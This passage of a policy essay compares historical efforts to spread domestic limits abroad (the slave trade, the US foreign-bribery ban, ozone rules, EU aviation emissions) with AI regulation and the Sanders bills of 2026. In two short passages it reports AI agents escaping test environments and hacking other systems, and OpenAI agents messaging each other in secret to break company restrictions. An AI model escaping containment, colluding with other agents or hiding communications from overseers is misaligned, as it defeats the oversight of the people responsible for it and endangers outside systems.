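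The text of an agreement gives earlier clues. Abbott and colleagues (2000), in the same collection, assess agreements by how legally binding they are, how precise their rules are, and how much authority they give third parties to interpret and apply those rules. The Vienna declaration of 1815 was weak on all three. An AI agreement would be stronger if it stated how much computing power a developer could use, let inspectors check, and named a body to settle disputes. But Britain's treaties of 1817 had precise rules and joint courts, and the slave trade still continued for decades.

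Which countries sign a treaty matters more than how many do. For frontier AI, the critical states are the United States and China. Russia, Austria and Prussia gave up little when they signed the slave trade treaty of 1841, and countries without leading AI developers would likewise give up little by signing an AI treaty. Their signatures would matter more if companies could otherwise move forbidden work to their data centres.

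Nadelmann's point about vulnerability is somewhat encouraging for AI, because the hardware for frontier training is harder to disguise than a slave ship with two sets of papers. This advantage would shrink as algorithms improved.

Another sign that a government accepts the norm is that it enforces it against its own companies, even when a foreign competitor benefits. Brazil did little to enforce its 1831 ban on slave imports, but it did enforce the ban it passed in 1850. If a company exceeded the limit and announced the result with pride, that would suggest the norm was weak. A company that hid the work or insisted that the rule did not apply would at least expect disapproval, although secrecy would make violations harder to count.

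The most demanding test of a norm is whether states keep the limit once nobody is forcing them to. Brazil kept enforcing its ban on the slave trade after British warships left its harbours. Comparable evidence for AI would be a government that kept its limit after the enforcing state stopped threatening it, or one that adopted a limit without a foreign threat or a strong campaign at home.

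## Bribery, ozone and aviation: three modern tests

Modern states rarely use warships to make others adopt their laws. If restrictions at home still give them a selfish reason to bind foreigners, the effect should appear in trade, where companies can tell their own government that they are losing business to less restricted rivals. The United States banned foreign bribery twenty years before there was a treaty against it, and limited ozone-destroying chemicals nine years before there was a treaty on them. The European Union (EU) tried to make foreign airlines pay for their carbon emissions but retreated within a year.

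### The American ban on foreign bribery

Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) in 1977, after the Watergate investigations led to the discovery of secret company funds for bribing foreign officials. The Act forbids American companies, and foreign companies with shares listed in the United States, to give a foreign official anything of value for an improper advantage. Listed companies must also keep accurate accounts, which makes bribes harder to hide.

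Other large exporting countries had no such law. Germany and Britain even let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income (Brewster 2017, *Enforcing the FCPA*). American companies complained bitterly, especially those that sold aircraft and weapons or built roads and power stations, because their customers were often foreign governments.

It is hard to say how much business American companies lost because of the bribery ban. In a 1981 survey by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, more than 30% of companies with foreign business said the ban had cost American companies sales. These were opinions, though, from companies with an interest in weakening the law. In 1995 the US government counted nearly 100 contracts, together worth $45 billion, for which foreign bribes had undercut American bidders over about a year. That total included the full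 value of each contract, although American bidders might have lost some of them in a fair contest.

### Why Congress kept the ban

Some companies asked Congress to repeal the Act. According to Brewster, the political scientist Ellen Gutterman argues that Americans objected to corruption so strongly that no politician could vote to permit it, whatever the ban cost. Brewster accepts that this mattered but doubts that it was enough. She argues that the Act survived because the government hardly enforced it. Between 1977 and 1996, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission brought only 40 cases. The ten largest penalties averaged about $10 million, and General Electric alone paid two-thirds of the total.

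The earlier payoff model includes only enforcement and repeal, but a government can also neglect a limit, which lowers its cost without a public vote. Neglect should also weaken the demand for foreign enforcement, because companies lose less.

The demand persisted, partly because prosecution remained possible. After paying $68.5 million in 1992, GE decided to stop tolerating bribery anywhere in its business. It also lobbied for a treaty that would hold its competitors to the same standard. GE's decision made the treaty more valuable to it, because a company loses more to rivals that pay bribes if it has really stopped paying them itself.

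Congress had already acted on the companies' complaints in 1988, when it directed the executive branch to "level the playing field" by encouraging trading partners to pass similar laws, according to *Senate Report 105-277*. Congress preferred that the negotiations go through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Ten years later, when President Clinton sent the finished treaty to the Senate, the White House (1998) again mentioned the disadvantage that American companies said they faced.

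But the Senate had unanimously called for international rules against bribery in 1975, before the ban, so part of the link between the ban and the later American campaign abroad is a selection effect. Several senators also expected a ban at home to give American negotiators more leverage, but for two decades it gave them little. A proposal at the United Nations failed amid Cold War disputes and a quarrel over payments to South Africa's apartheid government. In trade talks, other countries wanted better access to the American market in return for anti-bribery rules, and the United States refused.

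Britain, France and Germany resisted a binding treaty against foreign bribery because they feared losing arms and construction contracts. By the mid-1990s, bribery scandals at home had made this position embarrassing. The World Bank had also begun to describe corruption as an obstacle to development rather than a purely political matter. Transparency International, a new campaign group, worked with the chief American negotiator to build support, and GE lobbied through the International Chamber of Commerce. In December 1997, 33 countries signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires each member to make foreign bribery a crime. The scandals are a better explanation for the European governments' agreement than American companies' losses, which help explain why Washington kept asking for a treaty.

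### What happened when America prosecuted foreign companies

American enforcement increased greatly after the convention. From 1997 to 2016 the Justice Department and the SEC brought 428 cases, and the ten largest penalties averaged $484 million. Seven of those ten were against foreign companies, including the largest, $800 million against the German company Siemens.

Brewster argues that the treaty made these prosecutions politically possible. Foreign governments that had accepted the principle stopped obstructing American prosecutors and began to help them collect evidence. Prosecutors could then be strict with American companies without giving foreign competitors an advantage. A 2002 American law against accounting fraud also helped, so the treaty doesn't explain the whole increase. If Brewster is right, the ban at home created pressure for a treaty, and the treaty then allowed the government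 to enforce the ban.

Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, tested whether American prosecutors also led other countries to enforce their own laws. They followed the convention's original signatories from 1998 to 2008 and recorded when each country first enforced its ban. A country was twenty times more likely to do so if American prosecutors had already acted against one of its companies. Kaczmarek and Newman argued that an American case warned other companies in that country, won support for local prosecutors, and gave opposition parties an issue to use against the government.

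The result looks much weaker in a later test. Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover?*, used official OECD records for 29 countries up to 2018. With a similar method, they found that an American prosecution multiplied the odds of a first domestic case by 4.5 rather than 20. When they also included later cases, they found no clear effect on countries that had already enforced their laws once.

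Acorn and Allen also suspected that exports to corrupt countries lead to both American and domestic prosecutions. Germany and Britain, for example, export a lot to countries where corruption is widespread, which gives both American and domestic prosecutors more bribes to find. After they controlled for such exports, the estimated effect of an American prosecution on a first case fell to a factor of about 1.6. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.5 to 4.6, so American prosecutions may have had no effect or a substantial one. The data do not support the original claim of a twentyfold increase.

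Eight of the original signatories had still not completed a foreign-bribery case by the time of Acorn and Allen's paper. Leakage also continued. In Vietnam, bribery by multinational companies from signatory countries fell sharply after 2010, while bribery by those from other countries rose just as sharply.

### The American retreat of 2025

On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to open no new FCPA cases for 180 days, with individual exceptions. The White House's *Executive Order 14209* (2025) argued that excessive enforcement "actively harms American economic competitiveness and, therefore, national security". Companies had complained about competitiveness since the 1970s, and the complaint persisted even though a treaty meant to address it had been in force for a quarter of a century.

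The U.S. Justice Department lifted the pause after about four months, when it adopted new rules for choosing cases. Its *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025) tell prosecutors to limit burdens on American companies abroad and to consider whether a bribe deprived identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete. Prosecutors are not supposed to choose cases by nationality, but according to a footnote, foreign companies have historically committed the most blatant bribery.

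The new policy makes it easier for the government to relax the limit on its own companies while still enforcing it against their competitors. A government that cared only about competition would want this combination, but one that objected to bribery on moral grounds would want to stop it whichever company paid.

FCPA enforcement has fallen but not ended. During Trump's first term, the Justice Department averaged more than 40 enforcement actions a year and the SEC 14, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review*. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for January 2026* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's FCPA unit took action against three companies in 2025. The earlier average may include cases against individuals, so comparing these figures probably overstates the fall. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) reports that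 prosecutors dropped some cases just before trial but also won convictions and indicted a corporation for the first time in 15 years.

The pace was still slow in early 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Spring Review 2026* (2026). On 16 November the Justice Department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, a newer law that makes it a crime for foreign officials to demand bribes (WilmerHale, *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act*, 2026). The announcement fits the new priorities well because the law punishes foreign officials, not the companies that pay them.

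The American retreat also tests whether other countries will uphold the norm without its main enforcer. Nephew (2026), in *A Year Later*, argues that the pause and staff cuts have weakened American leadership against corruption. But Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that European countries intend to uphold the norm anyway. Australian and Brazilian authorities also resolved foreign-bribery investigations in October 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026*, 2026), but these began years ago, so they are little evidence of whether governments will open new ones.

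### Ozone and the American aerosol ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, insulating foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, while most European countries still allowed them.

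DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, and other American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). But American consumers had turned against CFC sprays before the government acted. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. Some of the loss would therefore have occurred without a ban.

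DuPont had lost more than any other company from the American limit on CFCs, but for eight years it tried to stop that limit from expanding instead of campaigning for a similar ban on its rivals in Europe. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to restrict other uses of CFCs, DuPont helped set up an industry lobby to resist. It also stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when the scientific case looked weaker and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules.

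The US government moved sooner. In talks before a 1985 framework treaty, the United States joined Canada and the Nordic countries in proposing an international ban on CFC sprays. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity instead. Each side wanted a rule it already largely followed and that would cost the other more. The American proposal fits the claim that states try to export their own limits, but the limit did not spread at that stage.

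### Why DuPont changed its position

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested, and that September the company announced its support for international limits.

DuPont attributed its earlier position partly to "the lack of growth in total world-wide CFC production", which had seemed to leave time for research. By the mid-1980s, growth in CFC use for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the decline in American sprays. DuPont's scientific explanation therefore had some basis in fact, although Maxwell and Briscoe think money was also essential to the decision.

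Ordinary CFCs had become a poor business. The fall in American demand had left factories with spare capacity, and real prices had been flat for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large chemical companies had the skills and capital to make them. Customers would not buy the substitutes while CFCs remained available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

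Repealing the aerosol ban would not have helped DuPont much, because consumers had already abandoned CFC sprays and the company's profits now depended on substitutes. The more likely alternative to a treaty was a stricter American law. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. DuPont told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace case study. The prospect of another unilateral limit seems to have done more to make DuPont a self-interested enforcer than the market share it had lost under the first one.

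DuPont's support also depended on American negotiators ensuring that the treaty gave European producers no competitive advantage. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted to profit from it. They eventually accepted limits partly because they too could sell substitutes. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) similarly argues that technological change and corporate strategy shaped the international rules, whereas most accounts emphasise how rules force companies to innovate.

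In the ozone case, moral and competitive motives strengthened each other. Environmental groups had made stricter American rules likely, which gave DuPont a reason to want a treaty. DuPont's support then suggested that a treaty was affordable. Before 1986, the same commercial interests had worked against environmentalists.

### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrialised members to halve their CFC production and consumption by about the end of the century. It also penalised countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members later restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.

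These limits reduced leakage directly, because a company could no longer move production to a non-member and sell the chemicals back to its old customers. Industrialised countries used more than 80% of all CFCs, so a country that stayed out lost access to most of the world's buyers and suppliers. Its position worsened as more governments joined.

Developing countries still had a strong objection, because they had done little to cause the problem, their use of CFCs was growing, and the substitutes came from companies in rich countries. At a meeting in London in 1990, industrialised countries agreed to end their CFC production by 2000 and to create a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Payments, trade limits and better substitutes all arrived within a few years,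 so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

The treaty did not give DuPont everything it wanted. Congress taxed the extra profits that companies made as CFCs became scarce, and it limited some substitutes because they also damaged ozone. Electronics companies, among DuPont's most profitable CFC customers, switched to cleaning methods that didn't need its new products. Even so, DuPont urged the EPA in 1991 to speed up the phase-out. By then it had invested in substitutes, so a faster end to CFCs was in its interest.

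### The EU and foreign airlines

The EU set out to bind foreign airlines and its own at the same time. A 2008 directive required every airline using an EU airport to join the EU's emissions trading system from 1 January 2012. An airline needed one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted over the whole flight, including the part over the ocean or another country. The EU could fine airlines that didn't comply and eventually ban them from flying in the EU.

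EU governments acted because the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency responsible for air travel, had discussed emissions for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding limit. The directive also allowed the EU to exempt flights arriving from countries that adopted their own measures to reduce aviation emissions.

American airlines challenged the directive in court. In December 2011 the EU's Court of Justice upheld it because the rule applied only when airlines chose to land at European airports. The EU therefore had a stronger legal basis for its rule than British captains had for searching foreign ships on the high seas. The EU's leverage came from controlling access to a large market, as it does under the AI Act.

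Foreign governments objected mainly to the EU charging for emissions outside its own airspace and keeping the money from the permits it sold. The immediate cost was small, because airlines received 85% of their permits free in 2012. China forbade its airlines to take part without government permission. In February 2012, more than twenty countries, including the United States, China, India and Russia, met in Moscow and listed possible countermeasures, such as new charges on European airlines.

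Airbus, the European aircraft maker, said China was holding up orders worth billions of dollars. In March, Airbus and several large European airlines asked European leaders to prevent a trade conflict. These companies had little more to gain from the directive, which already applied to every airline on the same route, and a good deal to lose from retaliation. Otherwise they might have favoured enforcement, because European airlines would have been at a disadvantage if only they had to pay.

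On 12 November 2012, the European Commission proposed to suspend the rule for flights between Europe and the rest of the world, citing progress at ICAO. Two weeks later, President Obama signed a law that let the US government forbid American airlines to comply. The suspension covered European airlines on those routes too, so the EU gave up its own limit on long-distance flights as well as its attempt to enforce that limit on others. It kept the rule only for flights within Europe.

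The threat may still have pushed other governments to negotiate, but the EU could not make them accept its own limit. ICAO agreed in 2013 to design a worldwide scheme and adopted one in 2016. Airlines in that scheme pay to offset growth in international emissions above a baseline, and countries can choose whether to take part until 2027. The scheme is much weaker than the European rule, which also charged for emissions below the baseline.

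The European aviation rule had little foreign industry support compared with the ozone treaty, and there was no replacement product that airlines could sell at a profit. Its targets could also retaliate against companies whose support the EU needed, whereas countries outside the Montreal Protocol had few comparable ways to hurt its members. The American prosecutors who fined foreign companies for bribery were also in a better position than the EU, because those companies' own governments had signed a treaty condemning bribery.

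| Condition | Bribery | Ozone | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that lost from restraint | American exporters | DuPont and other American CFC producers | European airlines, but foreign airlines on the same routes also had to pay |
| Why it chose enforcement over repeal | Congress would not legalise bribery, and some companies had adopted honest policies | Stricter American rules were likely, and a treaty would create a market for substitutes | It didn't: major airlines and Airbus sought a compromise |
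| Main lever | Negotiation, then prosecution of companies listed in the United States | Trade limits on non-members, with aid for poorer countries | Access to European airports |
| Power of the targets to retaliate | Limited once their governments had signed | Small for most non-members | Large |
| Delay | 20 years from ban to treaty | 9 years from aerosol ban to treaty | None before the rule covered foreigners; retreat after 10 months |
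| Result | Many laws, uneven enforcement, and an American retreat in 2025 | Universal membership by 2009 | A weaker global scheme in 2016 |

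## AI limits at home so far and the foreign pressure they produced

None of the main AI laws in force in December 2026 stops a company from training a more powerful model. The European Union, China and several American states put lighter duties on developers, and even these might make a government want foreign companies to face the same duties. Two bills in the US Congress would restrict American AI development much more, and both would use American power to make other countries do the same.

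### What the laws in force require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same four duties in recent state laws, the EU's code of practice and companies' own commitments. Developers must write a safety framework, publish at least a summary of it, assess their models for dangerous abilities, and act to reduce the dangers they find. New York also requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and Illinois requires outside audits.

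California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after strong industry opposition, and later bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan left out the shutdown rule. New York's legislators dropped compulsory outside evaluations from their bill after fierce opposition.

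CSIS concludes that the strictest proposals failed, while those close to what companies already did became law. Twenty leading companies had promised many of the same things at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. If the state laws mostly require what developers were already doing, foreign rivals gain little by avoiding them, which weakens the case that limits at home lead states to seek limits abroad.

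The EU's AI Act is more demanding. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported that month.

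The power to keep a model off the European market is the closest any of these laws comes to a limit on frontier AI. But it applies only to selling models, not to training them. In October, The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought the Act did not cover the testing of unreleased models because of its research exemption.

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Companies must keep their systems' output within official content limits, and a service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment. The measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. The rules can delay a release, but they don't cap training. Foreign companies that want to serve the Chinese public have to follow the same rules, so China has little competitive reason to press other governments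 to copy them.

### How Europe responded to its own rules

In an open letter in July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. They wanted relief from the rules at home rather than similar rules in the United States or China. Airbus had taken much the same position in the dispute over aviation emissions, when it asked European leaders to compromise.

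The Commission partly agreed. In November 2025 it proposed a simplification package that would postpone the Act's rules for many high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. It said the technical standards that companies needed were late, and it wanted European business to be more competitive. The package did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers over those models began on schedule in August 2026.

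The proposed delay would therefore help companies that use AI, many of them European, while frontier developers, most of them American, would still have their duties. The missing standards are enough to explain the delay, because they affected only the high-risk uses, though a government concerned only with competition would also like this combination, as it would the American bribery policy of 2025. The EU did not exempt its own developers, since Mistral also has to comply with the rules for general-purpose models.

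The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, so the EU did not need to persuade Washington or Beijing to adopt its rules. It has instead put pressure on companies directly. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations would respond to those incidents, not to complaints from European developers about losing business. In Europe, the burden of regulation led to requests for delay and partial relief, but there is little sign that it led to demands for foreign governments to regulate.

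### American pressure against foreign rules

A country whose companies sell AI around the world has a reason to oppose limits abroad, because its companies have to obey them. The Trump administration has opposed such limits. In early September 2026, all the members of the G20 endorsed principles that the United States had promoted as host. According to Forkast, the principles advise governments against creating new regulators specifically for AI.

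Three weeks later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, sided with the companies and promised that Britain would make the control of AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency and seek a single set of global standards.

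Miliband campaigned because he believed the companies' warnings, not because British rules had put British companies at a disadvantage. His campaign is therefore a fairly pure example of a selection effect, since concern about the technology led to pressure abroad without any costly limit at home. Britain had also just endorsed principles that favoured the opposite approach, which suggests that G20 governments don't treat these statements as much of a commitment.

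Washington has come close to a binding domestic limit once. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. A senior White House adviser then said the administration was considering an order that would keep such systems off the market until their developers had proved them safe. According to CSIS, the order issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government early access to their models. The compulsory measure that month was the export directive against Mythos and Fable, which targeted foreigners' access.

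The US administration has responded to the burden of state AI laws by trying to remove them. A December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds. State rules have still spread, with legislators in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts taking up bills similar to those in California and New York. Because California did not need to coerce Illinois, this looks more like the imitation that Katja Grace described than like enforcement.

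### The data centre moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. The bill combines a domestic limit on AI with pressure on other countries. It would immediately halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. Its definition includes any site used to develop or run AI at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

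Construction could resume only after Congress passed a long list of reforms and expressly ended the moratorium. The reforms include government approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses and share the industry's wealth, and a right for local communities to reject new data centres. Existing data centres could keep running.

As soon as the bill became law, Section 4 would require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those reforms. Noor notes in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that China would be among the countries affected. Most American allies would be affected too, because hardly any country has such a full set of laws.

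The United States would not meet the condition either when the bill took effect, so officials would have to compare foreign laws with American laws that Congress had not yet written. The condition requires foreign countries to pass the reforms but does not require a moratorium. A country that passed the reforms before Congress did could therefore keep buying American chips and building data centres while construction in the United States was paused.

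Congress waited eleven years after banning foreign bribery before it told the executive to seek similar laws abroad. Under this bill, the foreign pressure would begin at once, before anyone lost business. It would not depend on the third link at the start, because those harmed by the moratorium would not first have to choose between enforcement and repeal. They could still lobby for repeal later, and chip makers would have a new reason to, because they would have lost foreign customers as well as sales to new data centres at home.

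The export ban is meant to stop a global race to be first to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs, or to build an AI that "destroys the planet", according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The sponsors' motives are mixed, since the fear about jobs is partly about competition and the fear about the planet is about a shared danger. Both fears predate any American limit, so the bill can't show that restraint causes enforcement. It does show that legislators who wanted a limit foresaw foreign competition and saw enforcement, rather than exemption, as the answer.

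Much of the public support for a moratorium comes from worries about the local effects of data centres. According to Noor, towns and counties in states such as Missouri and Indiana have passed temporary bans, and in a February poll that made respondents choose between concerns about data centres, they picked utility costs 64% of the time. A data centre in China doesn't raise electricity bills in Indiana. Someone who opposes a data centre for its water use may lose interest once the company builds it elsewhere, whereas British abolitionists objected to any country's slave ships.

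The bill has made little progress. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's companion bill in the House dates from 24 June. It went to the Foreign Affairs Committee as well as the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Noor considered the Senate bill highly unlikely to pass.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

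In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a second bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill also restricts existing systems, whereas a ban on superintelligence alone would impose little burden today.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposed ban would pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. The EU starts to require risk assessments at the same threshold. After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell such systems.

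The bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The first on the list is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critique in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, points out that the bill's own sponsors say today's models can already do this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. If *Reason*'s reading is correct, the bill would outlaw much of what American frontier developers do now, and the United States would start losing ground to other countries as soon as it took effect.

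*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls, according to a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar.

| | Data centre moratorium | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate limit at home | No new or upgraded AI data centres | No work on systems above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and none on superintelligence or its listed precursors |
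| When the limit ends | When Congress has passed the reforms and ended it by law | The pause ends once a new department has rules, but the ban is permanent |
| What other countries must do | Pass comparable laws | Not build superintelligence |
| Pressure on other countries | Automatic ban on hardware exports | Agreements, work with allies, and export controls if the government chooses |
| Americans' use of foreign AI | Still allowed | Forbidden if the system has a banned trait |

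The superintelligence ban would place stricter limits on American developers than its international aim would require of foreign ones. That aim covers only superintelligence itself, so China could satisfy it for years while training models far above the American threshold. American developers would then have lost ground that the bill's foreign policy is not designed to recover, and they would have good reason to demand either a wider treaty or repeal.

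Fear of losing control of AI explains both halves of the Sanders-Casar bill better than fear of foreign competitors does. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, dwells on a July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents sent each other secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, but it doesn't mention losses to foreign rivals.

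The bill faces long odds in Congress, according to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Casar has since called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. *Reason* reports that he proposed it in November and thought some Republicans might support it. A narrower ban would affect less of the industry, but it would still restrict the work that METR thinks is speeding up progress, so the pressure from foreign competition might not be much smaller.

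### The objection that restraint surrenders to China

Opponents of the first bill immediately replied that it would benefit China. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag", and the Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed, refusing to "help hand the lead in AI to China" (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). Neither seems to have been persuaded by the export ban, which would have denied American chips to Chinese data centres too.

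President Trump made the same case in broader terms in September, two days before Xi Jinping's planned visit to the White House. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him telling the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China. These statements are in tension, because a short pause would hurt the United States less if its lead is large, much as Britain's ban hurt it less once war had weakened its competitors. The objection is stronger if the lead is only a few months, like the one Epoch AI measured.

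American chip policy already treats AI as a race in which only relative position matters. A Senate bill would speed up sales of advanced chips to allies and require officials to certify that selling them to an adversary would not weaken America's technological lead (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026). The bill would restrict foreigners but not American developers.

Sanders and Banks would restrict chip exports for different purposes. Sanders's moratorium bill would tie access to the buyer's laws, so China could in principle buy chips by passing the right ones, while an ally without them could not. Banks's bill would let allies buy chips whatever their laws, and adversaries could not gain access by adopting safety rules. Restraining China has much more support in Congress than restraining American companies, and no limit on AI at home explains that support.

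Other critics accept the danger but object to acting alone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause might be needed, perhaps for years, but that a permanent, unilateral ban went too far. Casar told reporters that some people in the technology industry also opposed a compulsory pause without an international agreement. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China's Communist Party, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". These critics want conditional restraint, and they would not need America to adopt a limit first in order to support one.

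### Developers as planters

A binding American limit would hurt frontier developers most directly, as the 1807 ban hurt the planters, and they already talk about foreign rivals. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down, provided other countries did too. Sanders included both statements in the findings of his moratorium bill, although neither had offered to stop first.

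By September the offers had become more definite. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). At the Security Council, Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

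These developers want foreigners bound by rules, though they don't yet face a serious limit at home. Their position is closer to DuPont's in 1986, when the company feared a stricter American law, than to the planters' after 1807. But fear of legislation can't fully explain their position, since Hassabis and Amodei made their offers before Sanders introduced either bill, and neither bill had much chance of passing.

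It is hard to judge how sincere the offers are, because they require nothing of the companies while other countries carry on. A company that expected no agreement could safely make one. Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their systems became too dangerous, and argues that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. A company would show more sincerity by supporting a law that bound it automatically once named rivals had accepted the same terms.

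Some current employees of leading AI companies go further and have endorsed the superintelligence ban, the Associated Press reports. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the present course. They resemble the abolitionists more than the planters, because they would have the same reason for wanting a ban if no other country had an AI industry.

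If Congress did pass a limit, developers would have more ways to respond than the planters had. They could lobby for repeal, as they lobbied against S.B. 1047, or they could move. Leahy and Alfour cite a New Yorker report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in the company's early days starting a bidding war between world powers, including China and Russia. Under a data centre moratorium, developers could also turn to better algorithms. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, and an equivalent system now costs about $73. A developer could make progress that way for some time on the computers it already has, so the loss to foreigners would grow slowly, and so would any demand for enforcement.

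### Chip makers and business users

Chip makers would have little reason to want foreign limits, because every country that stopped building frontier data centres would buy fewer chips, no matter which country acted first. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has campaigned against the existing American export controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them "a failure" in May 2025. The nearest equivalents to chip makers in the history of the slave trade are the manufacturers who sold goods to slave traders. They lost sales when Britain banned its own trade, and would have lost more each time another country followed.

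Businesses that use AI are more like British sugar consumers, since they want a cheap and capable product and don't need to care who makes it. The European companies that asked for a pause in the AI Act are the clearest example. American users also want cheap AI, but many of them support regulation. In a December 2025 poll that Noor cites, 60% of Americans wanted the sector better regulated to limit its harms.

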